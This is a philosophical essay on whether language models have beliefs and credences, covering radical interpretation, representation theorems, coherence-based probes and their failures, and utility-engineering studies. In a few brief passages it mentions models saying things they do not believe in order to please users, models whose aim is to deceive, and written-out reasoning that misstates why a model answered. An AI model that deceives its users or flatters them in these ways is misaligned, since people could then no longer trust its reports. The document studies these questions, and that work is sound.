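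The definition depends heavily on what counts as "appropriate", though. With no limit on schemes, we could interpret a stone as wanting to stay where it is and believing that lying still is the best way to do so. Even with sensible limits, Chalmers accepts that very simple systems have quasi-beliefs, including a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this weakens the claim. By the same standard ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, quasi-desired to know more about the people it talked to, yet the difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't feel like one of degree. Congdon thinks we must eventually decide whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs.

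### From correct answers to beliefs

Cappelen and Dever think we already have good evidence that models have beliefs in the full sense. They start from what they take to be plain observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and correctly answers the question "What is the capital of France?" They then add a network of connections between mental features. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a subject knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them. Answering is also an action, actions come with intentions, and intentions come with goals. They conclude that the model has beliefs, desires and plans.

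They claim only that each step is reasonable on the evidence, and stay neutral on the constitutive reading, which makes the connections part of the nature of belief. If we find Jones standing over a body with a knife in his hand, we have good evidence that he is the murderer, even though an innocent man could end up in that position. Similarly, they think philosophers' stories about mindless systems that behave exactly as we do show only that evidence of a mind can mislead us.

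One version of the parity reply concerns a character called Adam, who agrees that a model answered his question but denies that it knew the answer. Teachers set exams because correct answers are a sign of knowledge. If Adam accepts this sign from students but not from models, he is guilty of special pleading unless he can give a reason for the difference. But he could appeal to our long experience with people. Someone who can answer a wide range of questions usually knows the subject, but someone who has seen the exam paper beforehand may not, and language models have seen many exam papers in training. Adam needn't conclude that models know nothing, but he can ask to test them on questions whose answers they could not have memorized.

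Cappelen and Dever consider whether their own argument begs the question. An argument for the Loch Ness monster shouldn't start from sightings of it, because anyone who doubts the monster will doubt the sightings. Likewise, "ChatGPT understood my question" may be too close to their conclusion to be a good starting point. They reply that no starting point will satisfy every sceptic, and that people without a theory to defend almost always accept theirs. This is a weak reply to a critic who thinks people are too ready to see minds in machines, as some of ELIZA's users were.

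That critic usually argues that the model was built to predict the next token, and that this explains everything it outputs without mentioning beliefs. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this a debunking argument. They say it succeeds only if we can't accept both its explanation and the one that mentions beliefs, and its explanation is the better of the two.

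They doubt that it meets either condition. We can explain why a woman opened her umbrella by describing her neurons or by saying that she thought it was raining, and most people see no conflict between the two. So the debunker must either accept that neurons debunk human beliefs too, or explain why next-token prediction excludes beliefs when neurons don't. This is premise 2 of the parity reply applied to a different objection. "It predicts the next token" also seems the weaker explanation, because it would fit any output and so gives us no idea what a model will do next. The hypothesis that a model can work out what people believe is riskier and more informative, because it implies that the model will succeed at a range of tasks we haven't yet tried.

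Grzankowski and colleagues make an exception for reports of conscious experience. A model learns from text full of such reports, and this is plausibly the full explanation of why it produces them. For beliefs and desires, they defend a view they call modest inflationism. On this view, people's readiness to attribute these states to models is evidence that models have them, though further findings could overturn it. They concede that we have more evidence in the case of other people, because we can see that they act as we do and have bodies like ours. On the evidential reading, then, they have moved some of the burden of proof onto the critic, but they have not shown that any particular method of finding beliefs works.

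Cappelen and Dever wouldn't expect a probe to show it either. They argue that finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state. If neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, that wouldn't mean you were thinking about Argentina.

### Real credences and doubtful measurements

Someone could accept that models have beliefs and still distrust every method of measuring them. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) comes close to this position. It argues that scientists who attribute credences to a model generally mean this literally. One sign is that many of these scientists want models to be honest about how confident they are, and worry that a model might only imitate a well-informed speaker. This worry makes no sense unless the model has its own level of confidence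 to report.

Keeling and Street take these credences to be real mental states that help to cause behaviour, so they ask the questions that the evidential reading raises. They find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence, including that from probes, inconclusive. A probe can predict better than chance whether statements are true because the model's activations contain information about truth. But the activations might also contain that information if the model's desires happened to be stronger for true statements than for false ones.

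Their strongest doubts concern three other techniques: asking a model how confident it is, counting how often it gives the same answer, and reading off the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No". Counting answers, for instance, depends on a setting called temperature, which the user chooses. The network gives each token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. If "Yes" has a score of 2, "No" has a score of 0 and no other token has a chance, then at temperature T

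P(Yes) = e^(2/T) / (e^(2/T) + 1)

The model answers "Yes" 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 88% at 1 and 73% at 2. The network is the same in each case, so these frequencies can't all be its credence. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, but add that nobody has explained why even those frequencies should match the model's credences.

They also reject formulas that count only "yes", "no" and their equivalents, like the one Hofweber and colleagues use to define a model's credence. Answers such as "probably" and "unsure" express an attitude to the question as much as "yes" does. If a model gives 70% to "Yes" and 12% to "probably", there is no obvious way to combine them into one number. The probabilities can also change when we reword the question.

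People's reports of their confidence vary too, as Keeling and Street acknowledge. A person with a given credence may be disposed to report a figure somewhere near it. A defender of the parity reply can use this to show that noisy measurements don't rule out credences, but the reply doesn't give us a way to decide which measurement of a model to trust.

### Could the search have failed?

A presumption of rationality can guide a search for beliefs without begging the question, as long as it doesn't settle the outcome in advance. So we should ask of any such search whether it could have found no beliefs, and how likely that result was if there were none to find.

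Suppose a man takes or leaves his umbrella at random each morning. An interpreter watches him for ten mornings, each with a different forecast. If she may give him new desires every day, she can always make his choice look rational. She can say that he dreaded getting wet on Monday and enjoyed carrying an umbrella on Tuesday. Her success shows nothing about him, because she would have succeeded with anyone.

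Now suppose she must give him the same desires throughout and assume that he believes the forecast. If he takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is 40%, he must also take it whenever the chance is higher. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to take or leave an umbrella over ten mornings. Only 11 of them fit this rule: he takes it on no mornings, on the wettest-looking one, on the two wettest-looking, and so on up to all ten. A man who acts at random therefore has about a 1% chance of fitting. If someone with steady beliefs and desires would fit 90% of the time, a good fit is about 84 times as likely from him as from the random man, and the interpreter has learned something. (She hasn't ruled out a device that simply responds to forecasts, which is where worries about cheap beliefs come in.)

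One bad fit wouldn't show that the man has no beliefs, since he might be forgetful or distrust forecasts. But if everything else he did were just as random, every scheme with reasonable limits would fail. We do sometimes give up on interpreting behaviour, as when someone is having a seizure and we don't ask what he is trying to achieve by jerking his arm. On the constitutive reading, a man whose whole life was like that would have no beliefs, while on the evidential reading he might have some, like Lewis's paralysed person, but we would have no way to find them in his behaviour.

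Searches for belief in language models can fail too, and some have. No single set of beliefs fits the model that kept changing its account of itself after training on insecure code. Smolin and Wilder's predictions of capable models' answers could also have been wrong, but most were right. The circularity objection therefore fails for interpretations of behaviour, as long as the interpreter accepts limits like these.

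An interpreter can easily remove the limits without noticing. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model whose answers vary between sessions may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and may be saying things it doesn't believe. That could be true, but an interpreter who explains every contradiction as a lie can't fail, and neither can one who keeps inventing new desires. The suggestion is useful only if it predicts which users will get which answers.

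### Coherence trained in and coherence found

A probe has the same freedom as the interpreter who may invent desires. Suppose researchers train a probe with 1,000 weights, one for each activation it reads, on 400 pairs of texts. Each of the 800 texts sets one condition on the weights. A thousand weights can generally meet 800 such conditions, so the probe could give confident and coherent outputs for every pair even if the activations were random numbers. That coherence would come from the training, so the circularity objection is correct in this case.

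Testing the probe on unseen statements can show whether the coherence it finds is more than a product of its training. If the activations were random numbers, the probe's outputs for the two halves of a new pair would be unrelated. They would fall on opposite sides of 0.5 about half the time, so about 50 of 100 new pairs would look coherent by luck. If 95 did, the probe would have found a regularity that its training could not have created.

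That regularity might still be unrelated to anything the model has learned. Researchers can test this by repeating the whole procedure on an untrained network, which has the same design but still has its random starting settings. Such a network has no beliefs on any theory. But it still turns different words into different numbers, so its activations contain information about the wording of each text, and a probe might be able to build coherent outputs from that alone.

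| Training pairs | New pairs | New pairs, untrained network | Likely source of the coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherent | Not coherent | Not coherent | The probe's own training |
| Coherent | Coherent | Coherent | The wording of the texts or the design of the network |
| Coherent | Coherent | Not coherent | Something the model learned |

Goldstein and Levinstein describe a case that shows why the comparison matters. Researchers trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes trained with labels could then read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. But the activations might have been only a record of the moves, and the probes might have learned the rules during their own training. In that case the probes, not the network, would have worked out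 the state of the board. If probes did equally well on an untrained network, we should suspect that this had happened.

The researchers also tested the network itself on new cases. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves, and in one experiment they left all the games that began with one of these moves out of its training. The network played those games as well as it played the others. It acquired this ability in training, but the ability is still its own, just as a person's knowledge of arithmetic is her own even though she learned it at school. Training a probe raises a different problem, because the probe may learn something that the network itself has not.

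Researchers can test a coherence-based probe more strictly by checking whether it follows rules that played no part in its training. Contrast-consistent search trains a probe only on pairs of a statement and its negation. Nothing in that training requires "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain" to score no higher than "Rome is in Spain". A probe that followed this rule on new statements, but not on an untrained network, would have passed a test it could easily have failed. However, a probe that tracked a property such as "is believed by most Westerners" might pass much of the test too.

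## Why coherence alone leaves beliefs undetermined

The parity reply can answer the underdetermination objection only if people's beliefs have coherent rivals too, and a little algebra shows that they do.

### One gardener, two sets of credences

Davidson's interpreter used the desirabilities a gardener gave to rain (2) and to no rain (−1) to work out that her credence in rain was 1/3. But he started with only her ranking of sentences, and other numbers would give the same ranking.

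To find them, we choose four numbers a, b, c and d, and replace her credence and desirability for every proposition X:

P′(X) = P(X) × (c × des(X) + d)

des′(X) = (a × des(X) + b) / (c × des(X) + d)

The choice must meet three conditions:

- ad − bc is above 0, which keeps all her preferences in the same order.
- c × des(X) + d is above 0 for every proposition she gives any credence, so that no credence falls to zero or below.
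- c × des(X) + d equals 1 when X is a tautology, so that certainties keep a credence of 1.

Jeffrey set the desirability of a tautology at 0, so d must be 1. If tautologies are to stay at 0, b must be 0.

Suppose the gardener gives everything she thinks possible a desirability between −3 and 5. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.25 and d = 1, we multiply her credence in rain by 0.25 × 2 + 1 = 1.5, and her credence in no rain by 0.25 × (−1) + 1 = 0.75. We divide the desirabilities of rain and no rain by the same numbers. (The earlier gardener put heavy rain at −4, so c would have to be a little smaller for her.)

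| | Credence | Desirability | Product | New credence | New desirability | New product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain | 1/3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| No rain | 2/3 | −1 | −2/3 | 1/2 | −4/3 | −2/3 |
| Rain or no rain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both sets of credences obey the probability axioms, and both assignments rank rain above the tautology and the tautology above no rain. On the new assignment the gardener expects rain more but would be less pleased by it, so the products of credence and desirability stay the same. This illustrates a point that Hattiangadi and Stefánsson make against Davidson and Lewis in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*. Preferences of this kind fix only those products, so we can't separate credence from desirability.

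The freedom left over in interpretation can change which of two propositions we take someone to think more likely. Davidson thought this freedom was harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, but switching temperature scales never changes which of two days is warmer. If we raise c to 0.3, the gardener's credence in rain becomes 0.53 and her credence in no rain 0.47, so she now thinks rain more likely than not. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) explain in *Notes to Decision Theory* that any two different probability functions on a domain as rich as Jeffrey's must disagree somewhere about which of two propositions is more likely.

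That disagreement affects what the gardener's words mean. Suppose she holds a sentence true when her credence in it is above 0.5. She then holds "It will not rain tomorrow" true on the original numbers, but "It will rain tomorrow" true when c is 0.3. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that Davidson's interpreter then has no settled list of sentences to apply charity to.

How much an agent's credences can vary depends on how good and how bad she thinks things can get. For this gardener, c can lie anywhere between −0.2 and 1/3, so her credence in rain could be anything between 0.2 and about 0.56. If she could always imagine something better and something worse, every value of c except 0 would break the second condition, and her preferences would fix her credences exactly. Bolker, the mathematician who proved the main theorem behind Jeffrey's theory, describes the same two possibilities in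 *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*: either the credences are unique, or transformations like this one are possible. Few people's desires are unlimited in this way, and it would be odd if only those people had definite beliefs.

Preferences do settle some comparisons of likelihood. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives a test of whether someone thinks two incompatible propositions are equally likely, given that she ranks them equally. We join each by "or" to a third proposition, incompatible with both, that she ranks differently. If she ranks the two results equally, she thinks the original propositions equally likely. The transformation preserves this equality because it multiplies the credences in equally desirable propositions by the same amount. It can only change comparisons between propositions she wants to different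 degrees.

### A trilemma for interpreters who start from preferences

Some other representation theorems do deliver a single set of credences, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing theorem can help a radical interpreter. On their account, each one leaves the credences undetermined, requires people to meet conditions that no one could satisfy, or relies on facts that the interpreter cannot discover.

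Jeffrey's theorem leaves the credences undetermined. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem yields unique credences, but it requires preferences among acts that would have the same consequence whatever happened. Even a weakened version needs at least two such acts. Someone who thinks a meteorite might soon wipe out humanity would need a preference about an act whose result is the same whether humanity is wiped out or lasts another 200,000 years. She probably believes no such act is possible, and an interpreter could never offer her one.

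James Joyce added a second kind of attitude, being more confident of one proposition than of another, without trying to derive it from preferences. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* gives conditions under which preferences and comparisons of confidence together yield a unique probability function. But comparisons of confidence are part of what the interpreter is trying to find out. Richard Bradley instead added preferences between conditionals. For example, someone might rather learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken than that there will be beer if dinner is beef. Her choice between chicken with white wine and beef with beer would not reveal which conditional she would rather were true.

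The trilemma has limited force against Lewis, whose interpreter also uses evidence. But Lewis agreed, in a passage Elliott quotes, that fitting contents to the causes and effects of mental states would "underdetermine the assignment of content very badly".

### Other rivals that fit the same behaviour

Lyle Zynda changed the decision rule as well as the credences. He replaced each credence P with 9P + 1, giving a scale from 1 to 10. Instead of multiplying the utility u of each possible outcome by its probability, he multiplied u by the new number and subtracted u, then added up the results. Since (9P + 1)u − u = 9Pu, every total is nine times what it was, so the person makes the same choices even though her numbers for rain and no rain now add up to 11 instead of 1.

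We could treat this as a harmless change of scale, because it never affects which of two things she thinks more likely. But it shows that choices make someone's credences coherent only if we assume something about how she uses them to choose.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011) object more generally, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, that although a representation theorem proves we can describe someone as having certain credences, it doesn't follow that she has them. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that this could follow only if decision theory is part of what defines belief, as on the constitutive reading of charity. But even that reading doesn't determine whether the gardener's credence in rain is 1/3 or 1/2, since both descriptions fit her equally well.

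Other rival interpretations are harder to take seriously. J. Robert G. Williams described "bubble" interpretations, on which a person has almost no credence in events outside her immediate surroundings and doesn't care about them. When a woman posts a letter to her sister, the ordinary interpretation is that she thinks the letter will arrive and wants her sister to read it. On a bubble interpretation, she wants the envelope to drop through the slot and doesn't care what happens to it afterwards. Both interpretations make equally good sense of her hand's movement, and the bubble interpretation is coherent.

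Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask how a machine could learn what a person wants by watching what the person does. They divide the person into a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. The machine has to work out both, and they assume it is given everything the person would do in any situation.

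Even so, the behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. The following pairs of planner and reward function would each fit a man who takes an umbrella when rain looks likely.

| What he wants | How he chooses |
| --- | --- |
| To stay dry without carrying an umbrella needlessly | Sensibly, with some human lapses |
| Exactly the opposite | Against his own wants, except when he lapses |
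| Nothing at all | By a fixed routine |
| At each moment, to do whatever he in fact does | Perfectly |

Preferring simpler pairs doesn't settle which pair is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Reversing both the man's wants and his way of choosing adds only two minus signs to the program, so simplicity can't separate the top two rows. The bottom two rows are a bigger problem. They need little more than a program for the behaviour itself, which any pair has to reproduce, so they are about as simple as any pair that fits.

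The sensible account is probably longer, because it has to include the exact size of each human bias. For example, it must capture that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is longer but don't prove it, and all their results assume a reasonable choice of programming language. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as a mistake, since we often agree about both and could not have reached that agreement through observation and a preference for simplicity alone.

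An interpreter who presumes rationality can reject an interpretation on which a man always chooses against his own wants. But the same behaviour could come from rational choice based on mistaken beliefs. If the man wants to get soaked and is convinced that umbrellas soak people, he has a good reason to take one, and his beliefs and desires are coherent. This interpretation is still wrong, because he has had plenty of opportunity to learn what umbrellas do.

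### Any way of sorting questions will do

Coherence-based probes have the same problem in a purer form. Farquhar and colleagues showed how to turn any binary feature of a question into a probe that scores perfectly on the objective used in contrast-consistent search.

A probe can reach a loss of 0, the lowest possible, by tracking only whether a question begins with a vowel, regardless of what the question is about. If h is 1 for questions that begin with a vowel and 0 for those that don't, this probe's output is p(x⁺) = h for Yes and p(x⁻) = 1 − h for No. "Are cats mammals?" begins with a vowel, so the probe gives 1 to Yes and 0 to No. "Do fish have lungs?" doesn't, so it gives 0 to Yes and 1 to No. The two outputs always add up to 1, so the consistency term of the loss is 0. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is 0 as well.

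A second theorem covers probes whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. For any such probe and any way of sorting the questions, there is another probe that sorts them that way with exactly the same loss. To construct it, we subtract both of the original probe's outputs from 1 wherever it disagrees with the sorting we want, and leave the other outputs unchanged. The proof uses a slightly corrected loss that treats high and low numbers alike. As with the gardener, the transformation changes the apparent beliefs without changing the fit.

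These theorems show that rival probes exist, but not that training will find them. The probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations, and there may be no weighted sum that picks out questions beginning with a vowel. Which probe training finds depends on which features stand out in the activations. Burns and colleagues found that their method often worked well with very few examples, and took this as an encouraging sign that truth is a prominent feature and easy to find.

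Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it was prominent enough. They asked about the sentiment of film reviews and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. On the Chinchilla model, the probes' accuracy about the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of them had instead learned to sort the prompts by the added word, and did so perfectly.

A more realistic distraction was a character called Alice, who said in the prompt whether the review was positive. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues add that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one Alice had used, rather than her opinion itself.

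In a subtler version, Alice gave no opinion on the question, but the prompt explained that she dislikes capitalism and so always answers wrongly when a text is about a company. Nearly half of the probes gave her wrong answer on texts about companies but did well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, so whether a researcher would have found the right answer or Alice's depended on chance.

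Consistency may not have contributed much to the method's successes. Farquhar and colleagues compared the method with a standard technique that finds the direction in which the activations vary most and ignores consistency. The two gave the same answers more often than their accuracy alone would explain.

### Why more logic doesn't help

Contrast-consistent search uses very little logic, so an obvious improvement would be to add rules for "and", "or" and the rest. This would eliminate many rival ways of sorting claims into true and false. Take two unrelated statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Whales are fish". With "not", "and" and "or" we can build 16 logically distinct claims from them, including a tautology and a contradiction, and these form eight pairs of a claim and its negation. If the only rule is that exactly one claim in each pair is true, there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to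 sort them, but only four of these obey all the rules of logic.

But those four are the ways the world could be: both statements are true, both are false, or just one of them is. Logic alone can't rule out any of them. Herrmann and Levinstein generalize the example with the property of being true at world w, where w is a possible world, a complete way things might have been. At a world where Paris is in Italy and whales are fish, exactly one of every statement and its negation is true, and "A and B" is true exactly when A and B both are. Giving 1 to whatever is true there and 0 to everything else also satisfies every axiom of probability. The same is true of every other possible world, and only one of them is actual.

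A probe for truth at the wrong world would therefore pass any test of logic. Twenty independent statements allow over a million possible worlds, and each additional one doubles the number. Bubble interpretations of people work the same way. Such an interpretation gives the woman at the postbox beliefs that would be more or less true in a world where hardly anything existed beyond the end of the street.

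Most of these worlds pose no problem in practice. A language model learns from text written in the actual world, so its activations probably don't contain detailed information about a world chosen at random. The serious rivals are the worlds that the text does contain information about. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to represent the beliefs of political groups, famous people and followers of various superstitions, because this helps the models predict what such people write.

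Adding logical rules would filter out some of these. If 60% of people believe one claim and 60% believe another, as few as 20% may believe both, so "most people believe it" can break the rule for "and". But a single consistent person's beliefs could follow all the rules, and so could a model's representation of those beliefs.

Burns has suggested that a model may have so few truth-like features that researchers could list them all and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues think there are likely to be many. Either way, researchers would need more than logic to decide which feature represents what the model itself believes.

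### What settles the matter for people

Interpreters of people rely on coherence, but they also assume that people are often right about the world, respond to their evidence, act on their beliefs, and have beliefs about reasonably natural things. Each of these assumptions would require something different of a probe.

Davidson's interpreter assumed that a woman looking out of a window was usually right about the weather. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly propose that a probe should be accurate on subjects where we would expect the model to be right. We shouldn't begin with a model's opinion of string theory, just as we wouldn't begin to interpret a foreign speaker by asking about monetary policy.

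Requiring a probe to answer easy questions correctly brings back the labels that coherence-based probes were meant to avoid, though only for those questions, and it leaves the hard questions open. If we know whether 15 of 20 independent statements are true, and require the probe to get them right, the number of possible combinations of answers falls from over a million to 32. Those 32 include every combination of answers to the other five statements, which are the ones we wanted the probe for.

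We can extend a probe from easy questions to hard ones only if it tracks truth in the same way across subjects, which Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity. Even then, some rival properties match truth on every statement we can label. One is "true and easy to verify online", because we can't label statements that nobody can verify.

If the gardener has just heard a reliable forecast of a one in three chance of rain, Lewis's interpreter has good reason to prefer a credence of 1/3 to one of 1/2. Similarly, a probe's reading should change by the right amount when we give the model new evidence. Researchers can choose evidence that distinguishes between rival interpretations of the probe. Suppose the prompt contains convincing evidence for something most Westerners have never heard of. A reading of what the model believes should rise, but a reading of what most Westerners believe should not.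 A story can also tell the reader where the keys are without Alice finding out.

Herrmann and Levinstein chose accuracy over reasonableness as their standard because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on most of the good material on the internet. The question is much easier when the evidence is a paragraph in the prompt.

A belief helps to determine what someone does, so the state that a probe reads should help to determine what the model outputs. Many coherent patterns would fail this requirement, because a pattern can be present in the activations without affecting anything. But we can't say what effect a belief should have without knowing the model's goals. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model whose goal is to inform us and one whose goal is to deceive us would both do better with true beliefs, but would use them to produce very different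 text. A researcher therefore has to assume something about the model's goals, as Armstrong and Mindermann would predict.

Lewis thought that some contents are more natural than others, and so are better candidates for what someone believes or desires. Something is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before the year 2100, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. If two interpretations of Karl otherwise fit equally well, but he expects unexamined emeralds to be green on one and grue on the other, Lewis would choose green. He would also refuse to credit anyone with a basic desire to live a long time unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. Elliott stresses that this was only one of several constraints on content, and that they served mainly to break ties.

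A preference for natural contents would rule out a probe for "true if the question begins with a vowel, and otherwise false". It doesn't help with the gardener, because rival credence functions can be equally natural, as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson observe. It doesn't help much with Alice either, since there is nothing strange about a model representing what a character thinks.

Researchers also can't treat whatever stands out in the activations as natural, because "banana" stood out more than the sentiment of the review. The restriction to weighted sums already favors simple features, but it didn't prevent that result. To use Lewis's idea, researchers would need a standard of naturalness that doesn't depend on how the prompt is worded.

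### How far the comparison with people holds

When nothing in the evidence favours one interpretation over another, we can conclude that there is no fact about which is right. Quine drew this conclusion about translation. Whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached part of a rabbit, so "gavagai" might mean either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that he thought there was no fact about which translation was correct, rather than a fact we were unable to discover. Anyone who reasons this way about a model's beliefs should be prepared to reason the same way about the gardener's.

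Alternatively, we can conclude that coherence was never supposed to determine beliefs by itself, and that the world, evidence, action and natural contents supply the remaining constraints. A critic who says this about people can't object in principle to using the same constraints to look for a model's beliefs. The critic can still argue that they narrow down a model's beliefs less than a person's, perhaps because a model has no stable goals. But that depends on facts about particular models, which researchers can investigate.

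The parity reply rebuts the claim that coherence is useless because too many different sets of beliefs satisfy it. The same is true of people, and we still expect them to be coherent. But the reply doesn't support using coherence alone. No one has ever found out what a person believes that way, so a researcher who accepts the first coherent pattern in a model's activations is applying a lower standard than we apply to people.

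The rival sets of beliefs that make it hard to tell what a model believes exist in people too. A woman may know her mother's opinions so well that a search of her brain for a coherent set of beliefs could return her mother's instead of her own. If her mother always expects rain and she doesn't, we can tell which belief is hers when she leaves her umbrella at home.

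## Looking inside a model: what must be added to coherence

Researchers have less behaviour to go on with language models than with people, but they can see far more of what happens inside.

### Bets, payments and resets

We can find out which of two things a person thinks more likely by letting her choose between a dollar if it rains tomorrow and a dollar if her train is late. To find out her exact credence, we can pay her for accuracy. Suppose she names a number x for the chance of rain, and we pay her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If her credence is 0.7, her expected payment is 79 cents for saying 0.7, 75 cents for saying 0.5 and 70 cents for saying 1. Her expected payment is always highest when she names her actual credence, so she has a reason to report it honestly.

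We can describe the same bets to a language model, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out that it can't receive the money and might not care about it if it could. They also thought models had few other ways of showing what they believe, because models only produced text and did not plan far ahead. But researchers can read and change any number inside a model. Each new conversation also starts from the same state, with no memory of the last, so researchers can repeat a question as if for the first time, which a psychologist can't do with a person.

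Their point about behaviour is out of date for models that work as agents. During a long software task, an agent may search files, run programs and send emails, and each step may or may not fit what it has said. Suppose an agent reports that a database has a backup, and then has to free up disk space. If it deletes the database without making a copy, it has acted as if its report were true. Researchers can also restart the agent at the same point a hundred times, changing one line in one file, to find out what it would have done with different evidence. Lewis's interpreter needed to know the same thing about Karl, who could not be restarted in this way.

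Agents still have no stake in the outcome that we understand as well as a person's interest in money. An agent that copies the database first may doubt its own report, or it may copy everything out of habit. Asking the model for its reasons may not settle which. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of options that differed in several graded attributes, and compared the attribute a model named as most important with the pattern of its choices. The choices were systematic, but the stated reasons matched them only partly.

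### Preferences among outcomes

Davidson's unified theory starts from evidence about which of two sentences a speaker would rather have true. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected very similar evidence from 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

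They then looked for a single set of utilities that would predict these choices. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency from one answer to the next. The predicted chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the fraction equals 1, and the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

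Utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of triples. Random choice would produce them in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles.

The more capable models' preferences also roughly obeyed Jeffrey's averaging rule. Under this rule, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election is the average of the utilities of each particular Democrat winning, weighted by how likely each is to be the winner if a Democrat wins. Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes to predict utilities from activations. For the largest models, the probes' utilities predicted the models' choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices.

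These results partly answer Herrmann and Levinstein's doubt about whether models have preferences at all, but they concern only what models say they prefer. The model outputs a letter to choose an outcome, such as someone getting a parrot, and the outcome doesn't actually happen. When asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum they would save from a fire, even the largest models named the highest-utility option only a little over 60% of the time.

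Pooling the two orders can also hide inconsistency by making it look like indifference or a weak preference. Suppose a model always chooses x when x is option A, but only 20% of the time when x is option B. The pooled figure is 60%, which looks like a mild preference for x, even though the model usually reverses its choice when the options swap places. A model that always answers "A" would look indifferent between everything. Pooling can't explain the whole result, because the larger models were more decisive even after pooling.

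Even a perfect fit would not be enough for an interpreter to identify a model's beliefs. The gardener's two sets of credences both satisfied the averaging rule, and a model's preferences are likewise compatible with more than one set of credences.

Some of the inferred values are also hard to accept without other evidence. On this analysis, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny any such preference when asked directly. Lewis's principle of charity counts against attributing this value to the model. Before attributing it, an interpreter should look for signs of it in decisions other than choices between two letters.

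### Lewis's problem with a computer in Karl's place

Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the attempt to explain an AI system by its attitudes to propositions. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" would be active whether the system had a plan to kill humans or a rule against it. The attitude matters as much as the proposition, since a system that believes banks often refuse loans to a certain group is very different from one that has this as a goal.

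In Chalmers's version of Lewis's problem, the interpreter starts with the computational facts about a system instead of the physical facts about Karl. She knows the structure of its network, its settings, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and any relevant facts about its surroundings. Researchers can collect nearly all the data about an AI system, though nobody could collect all the data about Karl.

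Chalmers proposes that interpretability researchers aim to build a thought logger, a program that would list a system's attitudes as they change. His sample log for a chess program records the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that the program will win if it moves its queen to f8, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log would be endless, since anyone who believes that it is raining also believes that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, and so on. The logger could therefore record only active judgments. In a neural network, these would be in the activations, while a standing belief, such as that Paris is the capital of France, would be in the weights and persist when not in use. A probe reads activations, so at best it can detect such a belief while the model is using it.

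Existing methods are far from a thought logger. Researchers normally have to train a separate probe for each proposition, so they find only the propositions they thought to look for. One group has begun to address this by training probes to detect names, countries and which name goes with which country, then combining the results to read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The reasoning that many models write out before they answer is not a reliable thought log either. Chalmers notes that it often misstates why a model gave its answer and leaves out much of what led to it.

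To get from activations to propositions, an interpreter needs an account of what gives an internal state its content. Chalmers identifies two principles behind most such accounts. Under the information principle, a state represents what it reliably varies with. For example, some neurons represent edges at a certain angle because they fire when such edges are present. Under the use principle, what a state represents depends on the processing and behaviour it leads to. These principles roughly parallel the ones Lewis applies to Karl, whose beliefs must fit the evidence that led to them (Charity) and the actions they lead to (Rationalization).

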